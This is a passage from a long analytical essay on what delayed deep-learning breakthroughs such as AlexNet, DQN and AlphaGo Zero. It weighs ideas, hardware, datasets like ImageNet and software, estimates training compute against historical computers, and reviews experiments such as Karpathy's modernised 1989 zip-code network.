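Only the variational autoencoder would have been practical at its published size on a workstation of the early 2000s. The other figures are for experiments designed for the machines of 2012 to 2014, and most are cautious upper limits, so they are weaker evidence against the ideas view than they seem. Testing the same idea on a small network would have taken far less computation, as the zip-code example shows for Adam.

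### Whether small machines hid the ideas

Defenders of the hardware view reply that several of these methods matter only in large networks, so researchers with small computers had no reason to look for them. This argument works well for dropout. LeCun's zip-code network hardly needed it because the network had little more than one weight per training image, compared with 50 in AlexNet.

It also explains some of the history of starting weights. In 1989, LeCun's group was already scaling them to each unit's number of inputs. Their rule would have made signals fade in a very deep network, but their network had few layers and learned well enough.

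However, a deep network does not have to be large. A network with ten layers of 50 units has about 25,000 connections, fewer than half as many as the zip-code network, so a 1989 workstation could have trained it. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, showed that corrections tend to vanish or explode as they pass back through many layers. Researchers understood the problem 19 years before Glorot and Bengio published their rule, but they lacked a good reason to solve it, because a narrow, deep network offered little advantage on the small datasets of the time.

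The reply fails for the variational autoencoder, because it worked in a small network. The Helmholtz machine of 1995 already paired a network that compressed data with one that generated it, but trained them less directly. The simple change that let backpropagation train both together came 18 years later.

AlexNet's timing is a problem for the ideas view. The variational autoencoder and Adam both appeared after AlexNet, so it cannot have depended on them. Krizhevsky also did not use Glorot and Bengio's rule for setting starting weights; he drew them from the same narrow range in every layer. AlexNet did use ReLU and dropout, but DanNet had won contests in 2011 with a squashing function instead of ReLU and without dropout. ReLU and dropout made a network of AlexNet's size much easier to train, but convolutional networks could already beat their rivals on smaller images without them.

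In reinforcement learning, DQN's target network is a better example of an idea that came late despite needing few computing resources, since it takes only some memory and a few extra forward passes. Researchers have since found other changes that need little computation and let a network learn without replay.

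## The view that data, software and tools set the date

LeCun doubts that researchers think up ideas without regard to the machines they have, which both the hardware view and the ideas view assume in ranking ideas against machines. "The tools at our disposal fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit," he writes, and his main example is backpropagation.

### Why backpropagation had to wait

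From the 1950s to the 1980s, neural networks used binary neurons, whose output can take only two values. LeCun says this was largely because multiplication required so many resources, in both electronics and software. A neuron whose inputs are all 0 or 1 doesn't need to multiply, because it can just add up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and check whether the total is above zero.

Backpropagation does not work with binary neurons, because it depends on how much a unit's output changes when a weight changes slightly. If both inputs are 1 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, the total is 0.4 and the output is 1. Raising the first weight to 0.81 leaves the output at 1, so the rate of change is zero and there is no error signal to pass back. A smooth squashing function solves this, but its outputs are fractions such as 0.65, so every connection in the next layer has to multiply its weight by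 a fraction. According to LeCun, such units became practical only in the late 1980s, when workstations approached a million multiply-adds per second.

At that speed, the 3.2 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds of the zip-code run would take nine hours. (The real run took three days, so LeCun's group got only about an eighth of that speed.) A machine a hundred times slower would need five weeks, but it could still have trained a toy network. A network with 100 connections needs about 300 multiply-adds per training example, so the slower machine could have processed about 33 examples a second. Slow computers are thus a good explanation for why nobody read zip codes with backpropagation in the 1970s, but a weaker one for why so few people tried backpropagation at all. Habit may explain the rest, since researchers who had always used binary neurons had little reason to look for a method that required smooth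 ones.

### Software that nobody else could use

LeCun lists four causes of the loss of interest in the mid-1990s and four causes of the revival around 2013.

| | Decline in the mid-1990s | Revival around 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Slow computers | Cheap GPUs running at about 10¹² FLOP per second |
| Data | Few tasks for which large labelled datasets were worth their cost | Larger datasets with many examples and categories |
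| Software | The work of writing a flexible simulator; institutions' reluctance to release code | Open-source libraries that were easy to program |
| Methods | Not listed | Improved methods |

LeCun lists better methods among the reasons researchers came back, but he does not include a lack of methods among the reasons they had left.

His own software is an example of this lack of sharing. In 1987 he and Léon Bottou began writing SN, a program for building and training neural networks. It came to treat a network as a set of standard modules and worked out the backward pass automatically, so a researcher could rearrange the modules without redoing the calculus. Today's main libraries, such as PyTorch, use the same idea. But SN became open source only in 2002, under the name Lush, when its makers were leaving AT&T and few people were still interested in neural networks.

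Krizhevsky, by contrast, released AlexNet's code, and LeCun recalls that almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks within two years. The new libraries also included the many small engineering tricks needed to train a network well, so other groups could repeat the results. LeCun concludes that good results are essential but not enough to spread a method. DanNet's victories in 2011 drew little enthusiasm, which fits this conclusion, although those contests were also on narrower tasks than ImageNet.

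### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) generalises the point in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her earliest example of a losing idea is the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had difficulty making the parts precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

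Hooker argues that neural networks lost out for decades because they were badly suited to the CPU, the standard computer chip. A CPU can follow any list of instructions, but it carries out only a few at a time and has to move data to and from memory along a single channel.

Convolution requires many simple, independent calculations. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters, each with 363 weights, at 3,025 positions, which comes to about 105 million multiply-adds per image. A CPU does these a few at a time, but each of AlexNet's graphics cards could divide them among 512 small processors. Memory bandwidth matters most in the fully connected layers, where the chip fetches every weight but uses it only once per image.

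LeCun's group trained a network with multiple layers on a workstation in 1989, so Hooker's claim that CPUs made this impossible is too strong. Cireşan's GPU code was 10 to 60 times faster than his CPU code, so a one-week GPU run would have taken between ten weeks and more than a year on the CPU, which is slow enough to stop most research.

Hooker's most striking case is an image-recognition experiment at Google. In June 2012, according to Digital Trends, Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng trained a network on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube using 16,000 processors, and it learned to detect cats. Hooker reports that a paper published a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. However, suitable GPUs were already on sale in 2012, when Krizhevsky was using two of them. Between the two experiments, the field mostly gained the software and know-how to run this kind of network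 on GPUs, so the case is as much about software as about hardware.

Video game players paid for the development of GPUs, which were not designed for neural networks. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a system that let programmers use the chips for other calculations without having to write them as instructions for drawing an image. Understanding AI reports that CUDA attracted little interest at first, with downloads peaking in 2009 and then falling for three years. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, but the company refused when he then asked for a free one.

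Engineers had designed chips for neural networks, but the chips failed. LeCun says that some were too inflexible and others were built for types of network with no proven use. Hooker adds that without a consumer market, nobody could afford to keep redesigning them.

Some of her other evidence is weaker. She says that parallel computers of the 1980s such as the Connection Machine were designed for logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. But in Witbrock and Zagha's comparison, the Connection Machine CM-2 trained networks more than a thousand times faster than a Sun workstation. Its price and rarity better explain its small influence. She also says that Lisp, one of the two favourite programming languages of AI researchers at the time, was awkward for neural networks. LeCun and Bottou controlled SN with their own dialect of Lisp, so this difficulty could be overcome.

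A deeper problem is that the lottery view is hard to refute. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Losing ideas leave little evidence, because few people improve them or build machines for them. Capsule networks, a 2017 design, were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. The idea may be good but unsuited to those chips, or it may be mediocre on any chip. To find out, somebody would have to spend heavily on hardware and software for it.

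Convolutional networks are better evidence for the hardware lottery, because much the same idea did poorly on one kind of chip and well on another. But other things also changed between 1989 and 2012. Hooker herself says that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once and fails if any one is missing. If so, the date of success depends on when the last condition is met.

### How ImageNet was made

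In photograph recognition, a large labelled dataset was one of the last conditions to be met. Fei-Fei Li started work on one soon after she moved to Princeton in January 2007. She wanted it to cover most of the things people see, which one vision scientist had estimated at about 30,000 kinds of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, keeping about 22,000 nouns for countable things. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Li recalls that people did not believe in data at the time and worked with tiny amounts of it.

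To collect the pictures, Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) sent the name of each category to several image search engines, added words from broader categories, and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about 10% of search results typically showed the right thing, so people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that checking millions of images with the help of Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years.

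The workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so the group varied the number of votes it asked for. At least ten people judged each image in an initial sample, which showed how reliable a given set of votes was. If two people voted yes and nobody voted no, the picture had a 97% chance of showing a cat. For a Burmese cat the figure was only 83%, so those pictures needed more votes. In a check of 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the images were correctly labeled.

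The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about 100 times as many images as the small, carefully labelled collections most researchers used. The final version had 14 million. An existing dataset, TinyImage, was bigger, with 80 million pictures from the web, but they were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Deng and colleagues estimated that just 10% to 25% of those in each category were correctly labelled. In their tests, a simple method that labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in a collection worked better with checked images than with raw search results.

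Nobody could have made ImageNet this way in the early 1990s, because it relied on billions of online photographs, search engines to find them and a website for hiring the workers. All of these needed cheap computers and fast networks, so hardware caused part of the delay in data.

The 2009 conference gave the dataset a poster session instead of a talk. Li then turned part of it, 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, into an annual competition. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011, and she began to wonder whether her critics had been right. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25% of the images, except Krizhevsky's in 2012.

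ImageNet was public for three years before AlexNet made the first large advance on it, using a different method. The data was not enough by itself, but AlexNet could hardly have succeeded without it. Trained on the 9,000 images of Caltech 101, AlexNet would have had about 6,700 weights per image instead of 50, so it would have overfitted far more.

### The ages of algorithms and datasets

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to measure what had delayed AI breakthroughs. For six well-known advances, he compared the age of the main algorithm with that of the main dataset.

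| Advance | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue (1997) | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical translation, 17 | Text from the web and news pages, 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | Mixture of experts, 20 | Wikipedia and other documents, 1 |
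| GoogLeNet, near-human object recognition (2014) | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
| DQN (2015) | Q-learning, 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 |

When the breakthroughs came, the algorithms behind them were on average 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that creating more of them could speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

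Six cases that the essayist chose himself are weak evidence, and the way he counted favours his conclusion. He dated each algorithm from its earliest form but each dataset from the version the program used. All but one of the programs ran a variant of the old algorithm, and the variants were often new. DQN's target network, for example, appeared with the 2015 version. He also treats grandmaster games as Deep Blue's key ingredient, which is odd because the program won mainly by fast search.

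The comparison also leaves out hardware. The graphics cards AlexNet used went on sale in late 2010, less than two years before its victory, so by the same reasoning hardware was just as likely to be the limit. People replace both their computers and their datasets every few years, so the ones used in a breakthrough will usually be recent, even if something else had held it back.

The AI researcher Jack Morris restated the argument in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He names four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before:

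- deep neural networks, which learned from ImageNet;
- the transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models), which learned from the text of the web;
- chatbots, which learned from people's judgements of good answers;
- reasoning models, which learn from programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers.

Morris thinks the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer, some other architecture would probably have worked in its place. As evidence, he says that researchers spent about a year adjusting a different architecture in hundreds of ways until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. This suggests that the transformer is replaceable, but the researchers already had a transformer to match, and a year of adjustments is a lot of work on methods.

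James Betker of OpenAI similarly observed, in a 2023 post quoted by Simon Willison, that nearly all sufficiently large models end up at the same point if they train on the same data for long enough. He wrote that everything other than the data is a means of efficiently delivering compute to the task of imitating it. That efficiency strongly affects timing. If two architectures reach the same result but one needs a hundred times the compute, then at Schmidhuber's rate of progress that one succeeds ten years later.

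### Benchmarks and shared practice

ImageNet was also a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmarking in AI to the late 1980s, when American government funders had lost patience with the field and wanted measurable progress. They argue that deep learning beat its rivals without any major intellectual advance, because it gained more from large datasets and new computing technology.

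They also think benchmarks helped to push the rivals out. A test that measures only accuracy favours methods that become more accurate as they get bigger, whether or not anyone can understand the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), summarising their work, lists support vector machines and Bayesian networks among the approaches that faded after about 2014. This resembles Hooker's lottery, with benchmarks rather than chips helping to determine which methods succeed. But support vector machines had won ImageNet twice under the same scoring, so the test did not exclude them from the start.

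In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of recent progress mostly to shared data, shared code and public contests, which let a researcher repeat and modify another group's experiment within minutes. He points out that contests had greatly improved the recognition of faces, fingerprints and speech before deep learning. In his view, if another method had won in 2012, money and talent would have gone to it instead, and it would have improved in much the same way. He says other architectures that are easier to explain and need less computation could have matched AlexNet's gain. Researchers learned this only later, however, so in 2012 the field still lacked the ideas behind those architectures.

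ImageNet probably affected when researchers accepted convolutional networks more than when the networks began to work. DanNet, a convolutional network, had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 but persuaded few researchers. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says there was a stigma around deep learning, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet its acceptance might have taken many more years.

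### Handwriting, speech and games

The data view fits handwriting well. Labelled digits were available early, and convolutional networks were reading cheques by the mid-1990s.

This view fits speech recognition less well. LeCun names speech as one of the few other tasks that had large datasets before the internet, but groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM did not cut error rates significantly with deep networks until around 2009. The new systems were running on Android phones within 18 months, so the companies adopted the method quickly once it worked. Larger speech datasets may have helped, but the field had already had plenty of recordings for more than a decade when deep networks took over.

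Games are the hardest case for the data view. Wissner-Gross counts the Arcade Learning Environment as a dataset, but it is a simulator, and the games it runs date from around 1980. A simulator produces new examples for as long as somebody runs it. Tesauro could generate as many games of backgammon as his workstation could play, and DeepMind generated the 30 million games for AlphaGo's value network. AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. In each case, getting more data meant using more compute. The same is true of the reasoning models Morris cites. A compiler can check any number of programs, but the model has to use compute to write them first.

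The Arcade Learning Environment gave researchers a shared set of games for comparing their programs. That may have made DQN arrive sooner by making Atari an attractive problem, but earlier researchers could have produced the same kind of examples without it.

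## Could earlier computers have run the breakthroughs?

A program that learns from games generates its own training examples, so it needs only a computer fast enough to play and train. We can check whether an older computer was fast enough by dividing the number of operations in a training run by the number it could do per second, which gives the training time in seconds. The same calculation works for AlexNet, although the photographs used to train it were not available in the 1990s.

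### Counting the operations

OpenAI counted DQN's operations layer by layer. The first convolutional layer applies 16 filters at 20 by 20 positions, which takes 1.23 million multiply-adds. The second layer and the 256 units after it take 0.66 million each, for a total of about 2.5 million per forward pass. The 2013 program made about 5 million updates for each game, each on 32 stored steps:

2.5 million × 2 × 3 × 32 × 5 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

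OpenAI's estimate of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ is slightly low because it assumes three input channels, whereas DQN stacks four greyscale frames, and omits the extra forward pass that computes each target. Correcting both gives about 3.8 × 10¹⁵, which is within the factor of two or three that OpenAI allows for error.

Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 200 times as many as DQN. OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as many as AlexNet, or 1.4 × 10²³, but does not show its calculation. DeepMind's three-day run evaluated the network about 1.6 trillion times, based on 4.9 million games with roughly 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move. The layer sizes in DeepMind's paper imply about 17 billion FLOP per evaluation, for a total of 2.6 × 10²². DeepMind also trained a network twice as deep for 40 days on 29 million games, which the same method puts at about 3 × 10²³. OpenAI's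 figure lies between these two estimates.

A table of training runs in Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists TD-Gammon at 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, so DQN took about 130 times as much. Counts for old systems can be badly wrong, though. The same table lists LeCun's zip-code network at 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, 23 times the figure his paper implies. The network made 23 passes through its data, so somebody may have counted them twice.

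### How fast the old machines were

LeCun's figure for a typical 1990s workstation is 10 million FLOP per second, but some were faster. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) compares computers on Linpack, a test of how fast they solve a set of linear equations. One of the fastest workstations listed, Hewlett-Packard's 9000/735, ran at 41 million FLOP per second with standard code and 107 million with code tuned to the machine.

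Deep Blue owed most of its strength to 480 special chips that could only search chess positions. Training a network would have required the general-purpose IBM computer that controlled them. *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, an entry in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives that computer's Linpack speed as 11.4 billion FLOP per second, which placed it 259th in June 1997. ASCI Red, built by Intel for Sandia National Laboratories, ranked first at 1.07 trillion FLOP per second, according to TOP500. By 2008, Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos, had reached 1.03 quadrillion, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*.

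At these speeds, the three training runs would have taken this long:

| Machine | FLOP per second | DQN (2013), one game | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, early 1990s | 10⁷ | 7.3 years | 1,500 years | 450 million years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 1.14 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 days | 1.3 years | 390,000 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 36 minutes | 5.1 days | 4,200 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | 2 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.4 years |

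Deep Blue would have taken about as long to train DQN as DeepMind did. Mnih and colleagues report that 50,000 updates took about half an hour, so 5 million would have taken about 50 hours. DeepMind's training therefore ran at about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, hardly faster than Deep Blue's general-purpose processors and about 1% of the top speed of one of AlexNet's graphics cards.

Computers reached this speed well before Deep Blue. Mattson and Henry list the Linpack records of the 1990s in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*. Intel's Delta reached 13.9 billion FLOP per second in 1991, enough to train DQN on one game in 46 hours. The 1992 record holder, the CM-5, reached 59.7 billion, and Intel's Paragon reached 281 billion in 1994. At those speeds, training AlexNet would have taken three months on the CM-5 and 19 days on the Paragon.

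### Realistic speeds

Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well. All three in the table reached about 74% of their theoretical peak on it; OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* gives 74.5% for Roadrunner. For neural networks, OpenAI usually assumes 17% of peak on ordinary processors. The next table applies that figure to every machine and treats LeCun's 10⁷ as the workstation's peak, which probably understates the workstation's speed.

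| Machine | FLOP per second at 17% of peak | DQN (2013), one game | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, early 1990s | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 43 years | 8,800 years | 2.6 billion years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 10 days | 5.7 years | 1.7 million years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 hours | 22 days | 18,000 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 10 seconds | 33 minutes | 19 years |

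A good programmer might have done better than 17%, because convolutions can be rearranged into large matrix multiplications, which run nearly as efficiently as Linpack.

The shortest times in both tables are impossible, however, because a program can divide only part of the work among many processors. DQN makes its 5 million updates one after another. To finish in two seconds, Roadrunner would have needed to complete each update in less than half a microsecond, but Epoch AI guesses in *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* that a single message between two of AlexNet's graphics cards took about 5 microseconds.

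AlexNet would also have been awkward to spread over a supercomputer. Krizhevsky's program changed the weights after every 128 images, so more than 50 of ASCI Red's 7,264 processors would have had to share each image. According to OpenAI, most researchers still used no more than eight graphics cards between 2012 and 2014, because few had the software to train on more. Methods that could use far more chips, such as training on huge batches, spread only in 2016 and 2017. Someone with sole use of ASCI Red in 1997 would therefore have had to invent some of these methods first. AlphaGo Zero is easier to divide, since thousands of machines can each play a separate game.

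### The larger DQN of 2015

The 2015 version of DQN, which DeepMind tested on 49 games, needed much more computation. DeepMind's paper describes three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. This comes to about 9.4 million multiply-adds per forward pass. The program took 50 million steps in each game and made an update after every fourth one:

9.4 million × 2 × 3 × 32 × 12.5 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

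That is ten times the 2013 count. Deep Blue would have needed 23 days per game at its Linpack speed, or more than three months at 17% of peak. The early-1990s workstation would have needed 71 years per game, even at its full 10⁷ operations per second.

Training on all 49 games takes 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than twice as much as training AlexNet. At Linpack speeds, this would have taken Deep Blue 3 years and ASCI Red 12 days. At 17% utilization, it would have taken Deep Blue 13 years and ASCI Red 7 weeks. So Deep Blue could have shown that the method worked on a few games, but DeepMind's full 2015 result would have needed one of the fastest machines of the 1990s.

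### Memory, simulators and photographs

DQN also needs room for its replay memory. One frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so a million frames at one byte per pixel take up about 7 gigabytes. This assumes that the program saves each frame once and assembles the four-frame stacks when it needs them. Saving the current and next stacks in full for every step would take eight times as much memory.

Deep Blue had 30 nodes, each with 1 gigabyte of memory and 4 gigabytes of disk (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). The replay store would have fitted in memory if spread across at least eight nodes, but not in the 4 gigabytes that an ordinary 32-bit workstation could address.

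But a slow machine could keep DQN's replay memory on disk. The workstation in the first table takes about 46 seconds per update, and a disk can fetch 32 stored steps in a small fraction of that time. The program could also save the state of the game instead of the picture, and the simulator could redraw the frames when needed. At 128 bytes each, a million states would take little more than 128 megabytes. Memory limits would have made DQN more expensive and awkward to run in the 1990s, but probably not impossible.

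AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. No single node of ASCI Red could have held the network, since each had 128 megabytes of memory according to Mattson and Henry. Krizhevsky had a similar problem with his two cards, but on ASCI Red he would have had to solve it for thousands of processors. The whole machine had more than enough memory, with 594 gigabytes according to Intel and 1,212 according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*.

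The Atari simulator adds little to the computation. Mnih and colleagues say that running it forward one step takes much less work than having the network choose an action. DQN could also have learned from a real console. At 60 frames a second, an Atari 2600 produces 10 million frames in 46 hours, about as long as Deep Blue would have taken to train the network on them. The 2015 version needed about 38 days of play per game, but several consoles could have run in parallel.

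The lack of labelled photographs was a bigger obstacle than computing speed. ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet in 1997 in five days, or three weeks at a more realistic speed, but no set of 1.2 million labelled photographs existed to train it on. Uncompressed at AlexNet's image size, those photographs take up about 180 gigabytes, more than Deep Blue's disks could hold in total.

### Prices, access and failed runs

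The US Department of Energy paid for ASCI Red as part of a five-year, $900 million programme to simulate nuclear weapons, so that the country could maintain its stockpile without testing. Some of the work was secret, and Intel designed the machine so that operators could disconnect part of it, with its own disks, from outside networks. Few researchers could have obtained three weeks on the whole machine to test a neural network on image recognition.

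Roadrunner cost $121 million, according to Physics Today's *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (2013). Los Alamos used it to simulate viruses, nuclear weapons and the distant universe, and shut it down in March 2013, less than five years after it set its petaflop record. Training AlphaGo Zero at Roadrunner's Linpack speed would have taken nearly the machine's whole working life. AlexNet would have needed only about 1% of the machine for a little over two days, even running at 17% of peak speed. With the purchase price spread over Roadrunner's working life, that much machine time would have cost about $1,600, roughly the price of Krizhevsky's whole computer.

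Failed runs would have added to the computing time. Ten attempts at training AlexNet would have occupied ASCI Red, then the fastest computer in the world, for seven months at 17% of its peak speed. Ten attempts at training the 2013 DQN on a single game would have taken Deep Blue over three months.

Graphics cards changed what a laboratory or company could afford. Epoch AI estimated that, with no limit on cost, the largest model someone could have trained in three months on the type of card AlexNet used would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4. That would have required 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion at $300 each. If the cards ran at 33% of peak, training AlphaGo Zero in three months would have required about 34,000 of them. At the same price, they would have cost about $10 million, excluding electricity and the computers to hold them.

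### When the hardware became available

The table gives rough dates for when hardware became "available" in each of four senses. The dates assume the methods the three groups used, and a more efficient method could have run on less powerful hardware. For example, a program running on a microcontroller has since learned to play Pong.

| | DQN (2013) | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast enough machine existed | 1991 | Between 1992 and 1997 | About 2012, as tens of thousands of graphics cards |
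| A laboratory could afford to buy one | About 2002 | About 2007 | About 2012, for a large company |
| It could get time for one run | Mid-1990s | By 2008 | 2016 or 2017 |
| It could get time for many failed runs | About 2007 | Between 2010 and 2012 | 2017, in very few places |

Researchers could have used a computer fast enough to train **DQN** before they could have owned one. A Cray supercomputer listed in Dongarra's table in 1993 could have trained DQN on one game in under three days with tuned code. By June 1997, 258 systems on the TOP500 list were faster than Deep Blue's host computer, so a laboratory with good connections might have been able to use one for a few days. Tesauro worked for IBM, which owned Deep Blue.

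The dates for buying a machine are based on computing becoming ten times cheaper every five years. On that basis, a workstation of about 2002 would have run at around 10⁹ FLOP per second and trained DQN on one game in 27 days. By 2007, the same money would have bought a machine that finished in under three days, fast enough to try many variants. DeepMind published its result six years later. Even with some error in these estimates, a lack of compute alone is a poor explanation for the last part of the delay.

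**AlexNet** had much less room to come earlier. On the same assumption, a machine that cost as much as Krizhevsky's would have taken about 55 days to train it in 2007 and 18 months in 2002. CUDA, ImageNet and the graphics cards that cut the time to under a week all appeared between 2006 and 2010. Somebody could have succeeded a year or two earlier, but hardly ten years earlier without a national laboratory's supercomputer and another way to collect the photographs.

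**AlphaGo Zero** came almost as soon as the hardware allowed. Its three-day training run might have taken Roadrunner ten months at its Linpack speed, or three and a half years at 17% of its peak speed. The unnamed researcher in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* thought that even the original AlphaGo could not have come earlier, because the hardware did not exist, and that on academic budgets it would have taken nearly another ten years. The first claim is too strong, because a company willing to spend tens of millions of dollars could have done it with the graphics cards of 2012. But no company had much reason to risk that much on Go in 2012, since AlexNet had only just shown what such cards could do.

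## Experiments that swap the ideas and machines of different decades

Several researchers have applied newer methods to old problems, or run old methods on new machines, to test how far a change of method or machine could have moved these dates. All of them knew which methods had eventually worked, and nearly all used modern computers.

### LeCun's network with the methods of 2022

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network of 1989. He believes the original digits are lost, so he took the same number of images from MNIST and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details, such as how the two convolutional layers connect. His version misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than on LeCun's workstation.

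Karpathy then kept the network the same size and updated its methods one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the data | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
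| Dropout, and ReLU instead of a squashing function | 80 | 106 | 32 |

Cross-entropy loss treats the ten outputs as probabilities and penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right digit. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. With this loss the network learned its training digits perfectly but did no better on new ones. The large gains came from shifting the images and from dropout, which both counter overfitting. Neither ReLU alone nor extra passes without the shifted images made much difference.

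These results support the view that ideas lagged. Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without slowing down the finished network. Training took 80 passes instead of 23, which would have lengthened LeCun's three-day training run to ten or eleven days (Karpathy says almost 12). Shifting an image by a pixel is also very simple, and anyone with a 1989 workstation could have tried it.

The smaller steps in the table are weak evidence, because each comes from a single run and a difference of ten errors could be chance. Karpathy also judged each change by its test errors, so the final figure is slightly better than it would be on fresh digits.

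The search for good methods would have been much slower in 1989. The runs Karpathy describes on the small dataset take about 20 minutes on his laptop but would have taken more than five weeks on LeCun's workstation, even for somebody who already knew which changes to try.

More data helped too. With 50,000 training images, the old methods made 54 errors and the new ones 24. Karpathy points out that extra data slows down training but not the finished network. His run with the old methods made 100 passes through the data, so the network processed 30 times as many images as in 1989. That would have taken the workstation three months.

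After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer of about the same size could not match the convolutional network, and he noted that many later inventions, such as residual connections, matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that further gains would need a larger network, so a time traveller to 1989 would eventually be stuck "without a bigger computer". Modern vision networks use roughly ten million times as many multiply-adds per image as the 1989 network. The methods of 2022 would therefore have given LeCun's group a much better digit reader, but would not have let it recognise objects in photographs. Karpathy expects a similar pattern for the networks of 2022, in which changes of detail roughly halve their errors and further progress depends on size.

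### Linear learning with DQN's assumptions

DQN's success left open whether Atari games needed a deep network. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) went back to linear learning with features chosen in advance, which DQN had beaten.

Liang and colleagues suspected that DQN owed much of its success to assumptions built into its network. They designed features that copy these assumptions:

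- **Relative position.** A convolutional filter can find a pattern anywhere on the screen. Earlier features recorded which colours appeared in each of 224 tiles. The new ones recorded pairs of colours at a given distance from each other, such as yellow three tiles below red, wherever on the screen they appeared.
- **Movement.** DQN receives the last four frames. The new features also paired a colour on the current screen with one from five frames earlier.
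- **Objects.** DQN's small filters can pick out objects such as a ball or a spaceship. The final set of features grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs" and used their positions.

The complete set, called Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, but most never occur in a given game. The program learned the features' weights with Sarsa, a method from 1994. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the value of the action the program takes next instead of the best one, which makes divergence less likely.

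The table shows average scores for four games after 200 million frames of training.

| Game | Relative position | With movement | With movement and blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Q\*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 |

Blobs did not help everywhere. In Asterix they halved the score, perhaps because they merged separate objects.

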